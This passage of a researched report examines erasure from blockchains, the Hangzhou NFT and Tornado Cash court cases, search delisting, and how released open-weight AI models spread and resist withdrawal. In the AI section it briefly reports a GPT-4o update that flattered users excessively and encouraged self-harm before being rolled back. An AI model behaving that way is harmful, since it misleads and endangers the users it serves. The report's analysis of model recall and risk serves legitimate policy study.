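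Bitcoin hashes the header of each block twice. Ateniese and colleagues replaced the inner hash with a chameleon hash and added its random number to the header. An edit then leaves the input to the outer hash unchanged, so the old proof of work remains valid. They tested this in a modified version of Bitcoin's software on a private network, where rewriting a block took milliseconds, not counting disk access. They put the trapdoor in the source code for the test, so the experiment shows that editing takes little computation, but not that anyone can keep the trapdoor secure.

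Guarding the trapdoor is the harder problem. In the small version, anyone who sees the entry before and after the edit can find the trapdoor *x* by solving 5 + 4*x* = 7 + *x*, again using remainders after division by 11, which gives 8. Older chameleon hashes had this flaw, which would be disastrous on a chain where every node sees both versions. Ateniese and colleagues designed theirs to stay secure no matter how many edits become public.

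Someone must still hold the trapdoor. On a private chain, the operator can hold it, while a consortium can divide it into shares. For example, three retailers might hold 3, 7 and 9, which add up to 19 and leave the trapdoor, 8, as the remainder after division by 11. No two of them can work out the trapdoor from their shares, but all three can jointly calculate the new random number without showing one another their shares. The chain becomes immutable again if the trapdoor is lost, and anyone who steals the trapdoor can rewrite past entries.

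For a public chain, Ateniese and colleagues suggested sharing the trapdoor among all the miners, the nodes that compete to add blocks, although the joint calculation might become inefficient with more than about 200 miners. A small group could hold it instead. Ateniese and colleagues observed that seven mining pools, groups of miners that combine their computing power, then controlled almost 70% of Bitcoin's computing power. But a small group of holders would give a public chain the central editors its users had wanted to avoid. Calandra and colleagues warn that those who hold shares of the trapdoor could also collude to misuse their power undetected.

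Other designs put edits to a vote. *Redactable Blockchain in the Permissionless Setting* (Deuber, Magri and Thyagarajan, 2019) covers editable chains for networks that anyone can join, and came after Interpol drew attention to harmful and potentially illegal files on Bitcoin. According to Calandra and colleagues, voting makes editors more accountable, but a decision can take hundreds of blocks or several days, and the outcome depends on whether voters are honest.

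### What an edit leaves behind

Editing a chain still requires the nodes to cooperate. In the design by Ateniese and colleagues, the editor broadcasts the new version and every node must adopt it, even if a longer chain exists. The update reveals which entry is being changed, so a curious operator knows which one to save. *GDPR-Compliant Use of Blockchain for Secure Usage Logs* (2021) points out that any node can copy the old entry before applying the update, and concludes that the technique effectively gives no guarantee of privacy.

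Ateniese and colleagues accept that nobody can remove information from a widely distributed database, but argue that an editable chain at least lets an honest node delete its old copies and pass an audit. That is a good argument for the node's operator but a weaker one for Ana, whose name may survive on nodes run by operators who don't care about audits. For this reason, *A Systematic Literature Review of the Tension between the GDPR and Public Blockchain Systems* (2022) finds it highly questionable whether such an edit counts as deletion under the GDPR.

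Ateniese and colleagues describe how to make an existing chain editable by rebuilding all its blocks in the new format. The view reported in the same review, that designers must choose editability before the network starts, is therefore a little too strong. But the nodes would have to agree to move to the rebuilt chain, and people who chose Bitcoin because nobody can edit it have little reason to do so.

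Payments are also harder to edit than text, such as a name in a note attached to a payment, because later payments may depend on them. If the editor removes Ana's payment of 5 to Ben, the ledger may then show Ben paying Carla with money he never received. Calandra and colleagues find that many schemes handle such dependencies badly. They also report that editable chains have few real-world uses and that many designs are still at the research or prototype stage.

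### Ethereum's fork in 2016

Ethereum's users showed in 2016 that a public network can agree to undo something, though some of its members may refuse. The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract, a program stored on a ledger that runs when someone calls it. People had put almost $250 million into the fund, according to Fintechna's *The Blockchain Immutability Myth*. In June an attacker began draining the money through a loophole in the code. Calandra and colleagues put the loss at about $40 million.

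The community responded with a hard fork, a change to the rules that is incompatible with the old software. The new version included a one-off change that moved the money to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. Some node operators rejected the change and continued the original chain, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the proceeds. Both chains still exist, each with its own currency.

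The fork is a limited precedent for erasure because it changed who controlled the money from then on but left the attacker's transactions in the earlier blocks of both chains. Removing an old entry is much harder. Ateniese and colleagues calculate that rebuilding a proof-of-work chain from five years back would take about five years with similar computing power.

The investors also had a large sum at stake and a simple remedy that suited most users. Ana's request would offer other users no such benefit. Even in the investors' case, the AEPD describes the decision-making as improvised, because nobody had planned for such an event.

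Hard forks are not unusual. The AEPD counted around twenty in Ethereum's first ten years. Most were upgrades that the community wanted, so they generally did not cause a lasting split.

### The Spanish proof of concept

The AEPD used the same mechanism to test whether a blockchain could comply with an erasure request. It set up a private network using Ethereum's official software, with two validators, the nodes that approve new blocks. Both ran as virtual machines on one Windows computer. The network used proof of authority, which allows only approved validators with known operators to add blocks.

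The regulator created several user accounts and two smart contracts, and ran 19 transactions. It then tried to erase every trace of one account, in five steps:

1. A program searched a copy of the database for the account's address. It checked the transactions, the account balances, the contracts' storage and the receipts that record what each contract did.
2. It overwrote the address with a meaningless one consisting of repeated letters. Where the account had sent a transaction, it overwrote part of the digital signature, because anyone could calculate the address from that.
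3. The AEPD built the replacement entries into a new version of the software and installed it on both nodes.
4. Each updated node marked its new blocks to show that it accepted the change.
5. When most of the last five blocks carried the mark, the nodes replaced the old entries in their databases.

Afterwards, a block explorer could display only 14 of the 19 transactions. It returned errors for the five that involved the erased account and showed that account's balance as zero.

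The AEPD did not repair the hashes. In the three-block chain, this would mean blanking Ana's payment and leaving the old fingerprint in block 2. The network kept running because nodes rely on their own databases and don't constantly recheck old blocks. The AEPD calls this "inconsistency management". Users give up some of the proof that nobody has altered old blocks, and have to trust the process that authorised the change.

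That process depended on a good deal of central control. The AEPD listed twelve tasks, from collecting requests and checking that they were genuine to distributing the software and monitoring the result. A single entity, in practice one person, was responsible for nine of them. The nodes handled the other three: checking the new version, running it and purging any remaining copies. The AEPD suggested that a public network could distribute these decisions through voting, but did not test this.

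It also proposed carrying out requests in batches every month, or every three months where justified, to meet the GDPR's deadlines. That would mean four to twelve hard forks a year, compared with the one to three that Ethereum has typically had. A consortium of retailers could require its members by contract to install each update, but on a public chain thousands of independent operators would have to do so voluntarily.

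The AEPD presents the work as a laboratory test and says it does not justify building a chain without data protection and fixing that later. The experiment shows that the software of a major blockchain can tolerate an erasure. It provides little evidence that participants in a public network would agree to one, because a single person controlled both validators.

The AEPD has also dealt with a case in which the people holding the data had no common operator. A Spanish medical centre had leaked a file of highly sensitive patient data onto eMule, a file-sharing network that anyone could join, and strangers had downloaded it. The regulator formed a team to trace the copies by the file's hash. It ordered holders within its jurisdiction to delete their copies, but could only ask those in other countries to do so.

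## What courts did when a token or program could not be removed

In April 2022 a court in Hangzhou, China, accepted that a company could end a copyright infringement by sending the infringing item, which was partly on a blockchain, to an address from which nobody could retrieve it. The court did not require the company to delete the item. In November 2024 a US appeals court held that the sanctions law the government had used did not allow it to block a program that nobody could change or switch off.

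### The Fat Tiger token

The Hangzhou case concerned a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique, tradable entry on a blockchain that represents a particular digital file. This file was a cartoon of a frightened tiger about to be vaccinated. The cartoonist, Ma Qianli, had licensed his Fat Tiger series exclusively to the company Qice. A user of the NFT marketplace Bigverse uploaded a copy of the cartoon, with the watermark of Ma's social media account still in the corner, and had the marketplace create (or "mint") a token for it. Another user bought the token for 899 yuan in December 2021.

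The Hangzhou Internet Court's *Civil Judgment (2022) Zhe 0192 Minchu No. 1008* (2022) explains that the cartoon was stored on the marketplace's own server, not in the token. The blockchain held a hash of the picture, a timestamp and details of the publisher. The marketplace could therefore delete the picture as easily as any online shop could, although the token was hard to remove.

Qice sued Yuanyuzhou, which ran the marketplace. Qice wanted the company to delete the work from its site, destroy the token or remove it from the blockchain, and pay 100,000 yuan. During the trial, Qice dropped several other demands, including those for an apology and the seller's identity.

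Yuanyuzhou replied that a user had uploaded the picture and that it only had to review works after they were uploaded. It had already sent the token to a "black hole" address, so it argued that there was no infringement left to stop. Moving a token out of an address requires that address's private key, and the key to a black hole address is lost or unknown. Anyone can send a token there, but getting it out again is almost impossible.

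The company was still liable, because the court found that it should have noticed the infringement. But the court accepted sending the token to a black hole address as a way to end the infringement. It reasoned that the nodes of a blockchain usually cannot agree to delete data, so disconnecting the token and sending it to such an address could "achieve the legal effect of stopping the infringement". It ordered the company to stop infringing, which meant deleting the work from the marketplace, but did not order it to erase the token from the chain.

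Deletion may have been possible. The marketplace used a consortium chain built with Ethereum technology, and users could not move their tokens to public chains. The members of such a chain, like the consortium of retailers, may be able to agree to delete an entry. The judgment relies on a general statement about blockchains and does not record anyone asking whether this chain's nodes could have removed the entry.

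Sending the token to a black hole was also unusually easy in this case. The marketplace advertised that users did not have to create their own digital wallets, which suggests that it managed their keys. If a buyer on a public chain holds the only key to a token, a court can order the marketplace to stop displaying the token, but only the buyer can send it to a black hole.

### What the black hole removed

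Zhang writes in *China's Practice on NFT Digital Artworks in the Context of the Metaverse* that deleting the picture and blocking links to the token were not enough, because the token would still exist on the blockchain. Nobody could resell the token once it was sent to a black hole address, or view the cartoon through the marketplace once the picture was deleted from the server.

That was a reasonable solution for Qice, which had complained that someone displayed and sold the cartoon without permission. Only a record of the sale and a hash remained, and nobody can reconstruct a picture from a hash. The same step would not help Ana if a shop had written her name into a token, because anyone could still read her name even though the token could never move again. Sending a token to a black hole can therefore replace deletion when the harm comes from trading an item, but not when it comes from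 people reading it.

The court awarded Qice 4,000 yuan (about US$600, according to Asia IP's *What we should know from the first NFT infringement case in China*) for its losses and reasonable costs. Neither side had proved how much the infringer had earned, and Qice had not proved its loss, so the court set the sum itself under a law that allows between 500 and 5 million yuan. The token had sold only once, and the buyer had received a refund. The court added that a blockchain usually makes an infringer's profits easier to establish because it keeps a permanent record of every sale.

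### A duty to check before minting

The duty of care the court placed on the marketplace matters more than the award. Liability still depended on fault, but the court expected more of Bigverse than of an ordinary file-hosting website. A person who mints and sells an NFT of a picture needs the copyright owner's permission, and the marketplace should have known this. Smart contracts complete each resale automatically, so one infringing token can harm a series of buyers. The marketplace also controlled the process from upload to sale, and users submitted works for review one at a time, so checking them was feasible.

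The marketplace also earned money directly from the sales, taking 10% of the first sale price plus a fixed fee of 33 yuan. When a work called "a hot water bottle" sold for 60 yuan, the marketplace kept 39 and the seller received 21.

The court wanted marketplaces to ask sellers for initial evidence of their rights, such as an original drawing or a copyright registration certificate. The evidence did not have to be conclusive, as long as a reasonable person could believe that the seller had the rights. Marketplaces could also require sellers to provide a guarantee. The court found Bigverse's review procedure much too limited. Nobody had asked the seller to explain the watermark, even though the listing named Ma's account as the artist.

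The law firm Fieldfisher (2022) contrasted this with the treatment of the shopping site Taobao. Taobao asks individual sellers to prove that they own a trade mark only if they want to open a flagship shop, and it generally acts after a complaint. Fieldfisher found it unclear how much checking would satisfy the Hangzhou court, because searching the national copyright register was not enough.

Yuanyuzhou appealed, arguing that it had not charged for minting and that the lower court demanded too much checking. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court dismissed the appeal. It held that a marketplace must check a work when the user mints it, according to *Yuanyuzhou Company v Qice Company* (2023), a case summary from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. That timing is sensible because the marketplace can still keep the work off the chain. In the Russmedia case, the EU's highest court similarly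 required the company to check sensitive advertisements before publishing them.

Chinese courts disagree on the legal basis, however. The Hangzhou court treated the sale as an infringement of the right to make a work available online. *论 NFT 数字作品发行权的证成与扩张* (刘 and 林, 2023) reports that the Sichuan High Court decided in another case in July 2023 that selling or reselling an NFT falls under neither that right nor the right to distribute copies. It also reports that the Hangzhou appeal court corrected the lower court's language about "ownership". A buyer of an NFT does not own it under property law, although Chinese law can protect it as virtual property. In the American case, the result depended on whether anyone could own a program on a blockchain.

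### How Tornado Cash works

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that makes payments hard to trace. Normally, anyone who learns a person's address can follow everything that person does with it. Tornado Cash makes this harder by pooling users' money. A user pays, say, 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) into a pool and receives a secret key. Whoever has the key can later withdraw 100 ether to a new address.

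Withdrawals become harder to trace as more people use the pool. If only one person uses it, an observer can easily match the withdrawal to the deposit. If five people have each deposited 100 ether, any of them could have made a given withdrawal.

A new address has no money to pay the transaction fee for a withdrawal, and sending it money from the user's old address would reveal the link between the two. Third parties called relayers solve this by paying the fee and deducting it, along with their own charge, from the withdrawal. If a user withdraws 100 ether, the network fee is 1 ether and the relayer charges 2, the user receives 97.

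People have lawful reasons to use Tornado Cash. Tyler Almeida, one of the users who went to court, donated to Ukraine through it because he feared that Russian hackers would target him. But criminals use it too. The US Treasury accused Tornado Cash of helping to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by the North Korean hacking group Lazarus (Reuters, *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*, 2025).

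The developers uploaded the first contracts in 2019 and could at first change the pools' code. They gave up that power in 2020 in what they called a "trusted setup ceremony", involving more than 1,100 users. At least twenty contracts, including the pools, became permanent, and nobody, including the developers, could alter or remove them.

### Why the code was not property

In August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it. The listing covered the website and 37 smart contracts, at least twenty of which could not be changed. Six users sued and lost in the trial court, but won in the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit on 26 November 2024.

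OFAC had relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which allows the president to block property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest. The users argued that Tornado Cash was not a foreign person, that the pools were not property, and that Tornado Cash had no interest in them. The court needed only the property argument to decide the case.

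In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Willett began with the ordinary meaning of "property". Dictionaries from the time of the Act describe it as something a person can own. Ownership requires at least some control, and one of its most important parts is the right to exclude others. Nobody had been able to exclude anyone from the pools since the ceremony, so the court held that the pools could not be owned and were not property.

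OFAC pointed out that its regulations define property to include "contracts of any nature" and "services of any nature". The appeals court answered that people could own everything on OFAC's list, and that the pools were neither contracts nor services in any case. A contract needs at least two parties, but a pool's user deals only with software. The trial court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin, but a vending machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it. The appeals court also held that a service involves human effort, whereas the pools were tools people used to provide one.

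OFAC's last main argument was that Tornado Cash profited from the contracts, as an owner profits from a patent. The court found that the pools themselves paid nobody. Some fees went to relayers and holders of a Tornado Cash token, but through other contracts that people could still change. OFAC had not shown that any foreign national received those fees.

The court also noted that the pools had kept running despite the sanctions, so the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. That supported its finding that nobody could exclude them, but it does not show that sanctions were useless. Sanctions make people liable for using something, and a pool hides money well only if many people use it. If law-abiding users stay away and only one of the five depositors remains, that depositor is easy to trace. A ban on access could therefore weaken a program that nobody can remove, although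 users like Almeida would also lose their privacy.

### How little the ruling covers

The ruling interprets one word in one statute and applies only to code that nobody can change. In *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, Levin, McDonald and colleagues point out that changeable contracts may still be open to sanctions, because someone could own and control them. The court observed that developers could disconnect such contracts if they chose to comply.

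The Treasury did not appeal. It lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash on 21 March 2025 and presented this as its own choice, citing "novel legal and policy issues", according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). In its notice, OFAC (2025) kept one individual's property blocked. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* (2025) identifies this person as one of the founders and adds that two other mixing services, Blender.io and Sinbad.io, remained under sanctions.

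| Target | Who could control it | Position after the ruling and the Treasury's decision |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed pools | Nobody | Not property, so OFAC could not block them under the 1977 Act |
| Changeable contracts, such as the register of relayers | Whoever could alter or disconnect them | The ruling left room for sanctions, but the Treasury lifted those on Tornado Cash |
| Tornado Cash as an organisation | Token holders, who could vote on some features but not on the pools | The court did not decide whether OFAC could list it; the Treasury removed it from the list |
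| One founder | The founder | Still under sanctions |
| Lazarus | Its members | Already on the list before Tornado Cash, and unaffected by the ruling |

The users still wanted a final judgment because the Treasury might put Tornado Cash back on the list. In April 2025, a federal judge in Texas permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing the old sanctions, according to Law360's *Joseph Van Loon et al v. Department of the Treasury et al*.

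A federal court in Florida had upheld the same sanctions in October 2023. The Treasury lifted them while an appeal was pending, and the Eleventh Circuit then set the Florida ruling aside and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, according to CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal*. This ended the only other case over the sanctions, so the Eleventh Circuit neither endorsed nor rejected the Fifth Circuit's reasoning.

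The judges acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving uncontrollable technology outside OFAC's powers, but said that closing this gap was up to Congress. A new statute could, for example, prohibit the use of a listed program even if no one owns it.

*Van Loon* is consistent with the EDPB's rule that technical impossibility is no excuse. That rule binds the organisation that chose the technology, whereas the Fifth Circuit considered whether the government could block the code itself. The court did not decide whether the developers were responsible for creating the code, and US prosecutors pursued some of them separately.

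The ruling gives developers an awkward incentive to give up the power to change their code, because doing so puts the code beyond the reach of the 1977 Act, whereas keeping that power leaves the government something to sanction. Developers who give it up also lose the ability to fix mistakes or shut out criminals. To remove this incentive, a legislator would have to attach duties to the decision to give up control, because afterwards the developers can no longer change the code.

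### Removing the search result

European courts have more experience with leaving the material in place and making it harder to find. In 2010 a Spanish man, Mario Costeja González, asked the AEPD to have content about him removed from a website and from Google's search results. The AEPD refused the request about the website but granted the one about Google, according to Digital Watch's *Google Spain SL and Google Inc. v. Agencia Española*. Google challenged the decision, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the EU.

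The Court ruled in May 2014, four years before the GDPR began to apply. It held that a search engine operator is itself a controller of the personal data in the pages it lists. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the judgment, if the legal conditions are met, the operator must remove links to pages published by others from the results of a search for a person's name on request. This is called delisting.

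Delisting leaves the page online, and people can still find it with other search terms or open it directly. But someone who looks up the person's name, such as a prospective employer, is much less likely to come across it. The remedy doesn't require the publisher to cooperate or to have done anything wrong. Costeja González obtained it although the AEPD had refused to act against the website.

The CNIL ordered Google to delist links on every version of its search engine worldwide. In *Google (Territorial scope of de-referencing)* (2019), the CJEU held that Google in principle had to delist them only on the versions for EU member states. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-507/17* (2019), Google also had to discourage people in the EU from reaching the links through its other versions.

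EU law still allows a national regulator or court to order worldwide delisting in a suitable case, according to IPPT's *Google v CNIL* (2019). Without such an order, someone searching from Canada can find links that Google hides from users in France.

A block explorer is the closest blockchain equivalent to a search engine. If a court treated the two alike, Ana could ask explorer operators to hide her entry, whether or not the shop had done so. The comparison is imperfect because *Google Spain* concerned searches for a person's name, while people usually search an explorer for an address or a transaction number. It would fit best if the shop had written Ana's name into a transaction and the explorer let people search for it.

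Hiding the entry in block explorers would also be less effective than delisting a web page. Most people rely on a few large search engines, so removing a page from their results can make it hard to find. But anyone who runs a full node can build another explorer from the same data. Similarly, OFAC listed Tornado Cash's website, but users could reach the pools without it.

These remedies are even less suitable for the potentially illegal files that people have stored on Bitcoin, which Interpol has warned about. Hiding such a file from search results would help a victim shown in it by reducing the number of people who see it, but every full node would still hold a copy. If the law in a node operator's country prohibits possessing the file, the operator has to delete the local copy, which neither a search engine nor a black hole address can do.

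## How released weights spread and what withdrawing them achieves

A developer that discovers a dangerous capability in its open-weight model can delete the official download page within minutes. This stops new downloads from that page, but all existing copies still work, and so do the versions other people have made from them.

### How one file becomes many

When a company uploads a language model with 8 billion weights to Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, the first copies are direct downloads, which are hard to count. Hugging Face recorded 2.045 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in 2026 up to August, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion in six months.

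Neither figure shows how many people have a copy. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download (Lambert and Brand, 2026, *The ATOM Report*). A test program that fetches the model 1,000 times therefore adds 1,000 to the count, while a company that downloads it once and copies it to 1,000 of its own servers adds only one.

Anyone who has the file can upload it again, creating a mirror. A hosting site can search for exact copies by their hash, as the AEPD did to trace the leaked medical file on eMule.

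Many users also want a smaller file that runs on an ordinary computer. They get it by quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. The company's model takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The compressed file has a different hash, and someone other than the developer usually makes it. Of 28,531 versions of Qwen models in GGUF, a popular format for home computers, Alibaba's Qwen team had published 54, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Alibaba could delete those 54 itself but would have to ask other people to delete the remaining 28,477.

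Some users fine-tune a released model and publish either the whole altered model or only an adapter, a small file of adjustments that needs the original model to work. Other people then build on these versions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes a family that began with one of IBM's Granite models, which had 18 direct descendants, five of them fine-tuned and the rest compressed. Only two of these had descendants of their own, but the family grew to 147 models over five generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face were of models that had been modified at least twice.

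The Qwen family is far larger. Hugging Face counted 151,448 descendants in August 2026 and, according to Constellation Research, estimated that users added 180 to 210 a day. At that rate, if Alibaba discovered a problem 90 days after releasing a model, users would already have added 16,200 to 18,900 descendants, although many would derive from other Qwen models.

A merge combines two or more models, for instance by averaging their weights. If a weight is 0.8 in one model and 0.2 in the other, averaging makes it 0.5. The merged file contains neither original number, but it may keep abilities from both models. Laufer and colleagues found that merges were much rarer than other descendants.

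Finally, someone can collect a model's answers to many questions and train another model on them, a process called distillation. The second model can acquire some of the first one's abilities without containing any of its weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to train several smaller ones this way. By May 2026 one of these, built on a Qwen model, had 24.7 million downloads, almost as many as R1, according to Lambert and Brand.

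| Type of copy | Who could delete it | How the developer might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct download | The person or company that downloaded it | Its own records, if it made users register |
| Mirror | The uploader or the hosting site | The file's hash |
| Compressed version | Its maker, the hosting site and anyone who downloaded it | The name of the original model, if the maker gave it |
| Fine-tuned version or merge | The same people | The name of the original, or a comparison of the weights |
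| Model trained on the original's answers | Its developer, the hosting site and anyone who downloaded it | Mainly what its developer discloses about the training |

Uploaders' descriptions of their models are not a reliable guide. Laufer and colleagues found that a model's description was on average about twice as long as those of its direct descendants. About 15% of descendants had a different licence from their parent, usually a looser one, even where this might break the original terms. Someone who downloads a distant descendant may therefore never see the first developer's conditions.

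Comparing weights is a better way to trace how models are related. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that have reconstructed models' family trees from their weights alone. People can evade these methods with some effort, and the methods cannot find a file on a private computer.

### What survived four withdrawals

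In March 2023, about a week after Meta began offering the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only, someone shared them over BitTorrent, a network in which users pass files directly to one another. Meta sent takedown notices to websites. These notices could get web pages removed, but they could not stop BitTorrent users from sharing the file, because no central site held it.

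Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and re-uploaded it to Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. Android Authority reported that the developers' Discord channel had a link to several mirrors.

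OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, put WizardLM-2 online just before Microsoft withdrew it, and was still inviting people to try it afterwards under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". But Microsoft had withdrawn the model over a missed test, without announcing a danger, so companies and users had little reason to delete their copies. They might respond differently to a credible warning about biological weapons.

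In August 2024 the company Runway took down its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, and software that fetched the model from that page stopped working. When a forum user asked for help with the resulting error, someone recommended a community copy with the same content. In November 2025 the download counter for that copy on Hugging Face showed 2.36 million.

Another archive, Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, offers two versions. One has the same hash as Runway's file. The other stores the weights at lower precision, so a search for the original hash would miss it.

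The largest of the four withdrawals took place on Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804, or 15%, were adapters for imitating real people. People had used the site to make sexual images of others without their consent. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models that imitate real people. It deleted at least 50,000, most of them of female celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

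Civitai had announced the ban in advance, and its users organised to preserve the models. They shared a program for moving models to Hugging Face in batches and gave the copies uninformative names such as "Test model". They also built a website where anyone could find a copy by entering the deleted model's name, old address or hash. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face this way.

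That is about a tenth of what Civitai deleted. The rest may have survived on private disks or other sites, but it had at least become harder to find. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* later found that much of the archive was still on Hugging Face and easy to locate. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models made for harmful uses, cites a list of Civitai mirrors and a guide to finding deleted Civitai models, both from 2026.

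### What hosting sites remove

404 Media's reporter looked for the Civitai models using a spreadsheet from Wagner and Cetinic that included their hashes, and Hugging Face could have done the same. Hugging Face did not answer the reporter's questions. Its rules forbade sexual content created without consent but did not explicitly forbid models that imitate real people.

Hugging Face removes some models itself, though not always consistently. It took down models that imitated the Chinese president singing but left similar ones of Joe Biden online, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. It also received a request to take down Stable Diffusion 1.5, well before Runway deleted the page. It marked the model's rights as disputed and waited for a formal legal request, as the discussion thread *Report : Legal issue(s)* shows.

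The size of model-hosting sites is part of the problem. Hugging Face had 2.96 million public model pages by August 2026, and Casper and colleagues note that such sites struggle to identify models that break their rules. A hash search takes little compute and could catch exact copies, but finding altered ones requires testing the models or comparing their weights.

### The arithmetic of an incomplete recall

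Suppose 1,000 people have a copy of a dangerous model and the developer asks all of them to delete it. Each has a 99% chance of complying, independently of the others. On average, 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 copies remain. The chance that all 1,000 people comply, leaving no copies, is 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 0.004%.

| Chance that each holder complies | Copies left on average | Chance that none is left |
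|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

If a million people have a copy, even 99.99% compliance with a recall would leave 100 copies on average. A recall is more likely to succeed if the model is obscure, and about 86% of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. If 150 people have a copy and each has a 99% chance of complying, the chance that no copies are left is 22%.

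These figures are optimistic because they assume that the developer can reach every holder and that holders decide independently. The Civitai ban prompted some users to work together to save models. If 990 of the 1,000 holders always comply and ten never do, ten copies remain, as in the first example, but the chance that all copies are deleted falls to zero. The number can also return to 1,000 if one of the ten uploads the model and 990 people download it.

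### What the developer can still do

The developer's first option is to stop hosting the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that this cannot undo a release but will probably slow the spread. Programs that download the model each time they run also lose access to it, as Runway's users discovered, but people who have saved their own copies are unaffected.

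The developer can also notify the users it knows about. If it required people to register before downloading, it has a list of them, much as a consortium has a list of its members, but the list omits anyone who got the model from a mirror or a friend. Companies that run the model for others are often the most useful to contact, because one of them may serve thousands of users and has a reputation to protect.

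Changing the licence achieves less. The developer can attach stricter terms to future releases, but many models come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants its copyright permissions irrevocably. Under other licences the developer may be able to sue, and some governments can order a recall. A lawsuit or recall order may persuade a company to delete its copy, but a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack.

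Releasing a safer version is the most constructive option, and the UK AI Security Institute suggests it as a way to make the harmful model obsolete sooner. New users will probably choose the version on the official page, and some existing users will switch if it is also better. But the new version doesn't automatically replace copies people have already downloaded. Those copies run without contacting the developer, so they work offline and don't expire.

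In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year. According to Lambert and Brand, that model had been downloaded 37.8 million times by May 2026.

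### Keeping casual users out

Withdrawal can still be worthwhile if it makes a model harder to get. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that developers are responsible for creating models, but that distribution sites are mainly responsible for how accessible those models are. Ease of access matters a great deal for sexual deepfakes, because many of the people who make them have no special skill or determination. If the extra effort deters half of them, there will be fewer victims. Ease of access matters less for a biological attack, because a single copy of the model is enough.

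The size of the largest models in late 2026 strengthens the case for withdrawal. Chinese labs released open models with up to 2.78 trillion weights that year, according to The AI Wire. Even at 4 bits per weight, such a model takes up about 1,400 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people can use it only through companies with suitable machines, so casual users lose access if those companies drop it.

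A well-funded group could still rent the hardware, and others could use the large model's answers to train a smaller one, as DeepSeek did with R1. Small models are also much more widespread. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of downloads from Hugging Face, compared with 1% for those with more than 100 billion.

### Whether old models fade away

Another argument is that a withdrawn model soon stops mattering because people move on to better ones. Hugging Face (2026) reports that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average.

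Download figures seem to contradict this, but they are weak evidence about dangerous models. Of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in August 2026, 13 dated from 2022 and none from 2026. However, one of the older models, with 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, is a small program that turns text into numbers, useful for searching documents but not for planning an attack. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a better counterexample, because people were still downloading it in large numbers three years after its release, even though Comfy-Org describes it as several major generations behind.

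An outdated model keeps its abilities. If a model could help someone make a pathogen in 2026, the same file can do so in 2030. People may stop using it because newer open models are better at the same task, but then the newer models pose the danger.

### The harm a model adds

The strongest argument against worrying about any single copy is that a model should be judged by the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. In an invented example, an attacker succeeds in 2% of attempts with textbooks and a search engine, 3% with the best model already available and 3.2% with a new model. The new model adds 0.2 percentage points, so even if its developer could delete every copy, the attacker's success rate would only fall to 3%.

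OpenAI reasoned this way before it released gpt-oss. It trained the model to carry out malicious tasks, tested the result and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this compares each model with a baseline that can rise with each release. If ten developers each add 0.2 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, each can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they raise that chance from 3% to 5%. The comparison also depends on good tests of each model, but within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without publishing comparable evaluations.

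The added-harm argument is a sound way to estimate what withdrawing a model can achieve, but a poor justification for releasing one. If ten similar models are available, withdrawing one prevents little harm. Withdrawal achieves the most when a model can do something dangerous that no other available model can, but attackers then also have the most reason to keep a copy.

Even then, the benefit may not last long. Chinese labs released very large open models almost every month of 2026, so another developer might soon match the withdrawn model. A delay of a few months could still be useful if others use it to prepare, for example by having companies that make DNA to order tighten their checks on what customers buy.

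## Unlearning a capability after training

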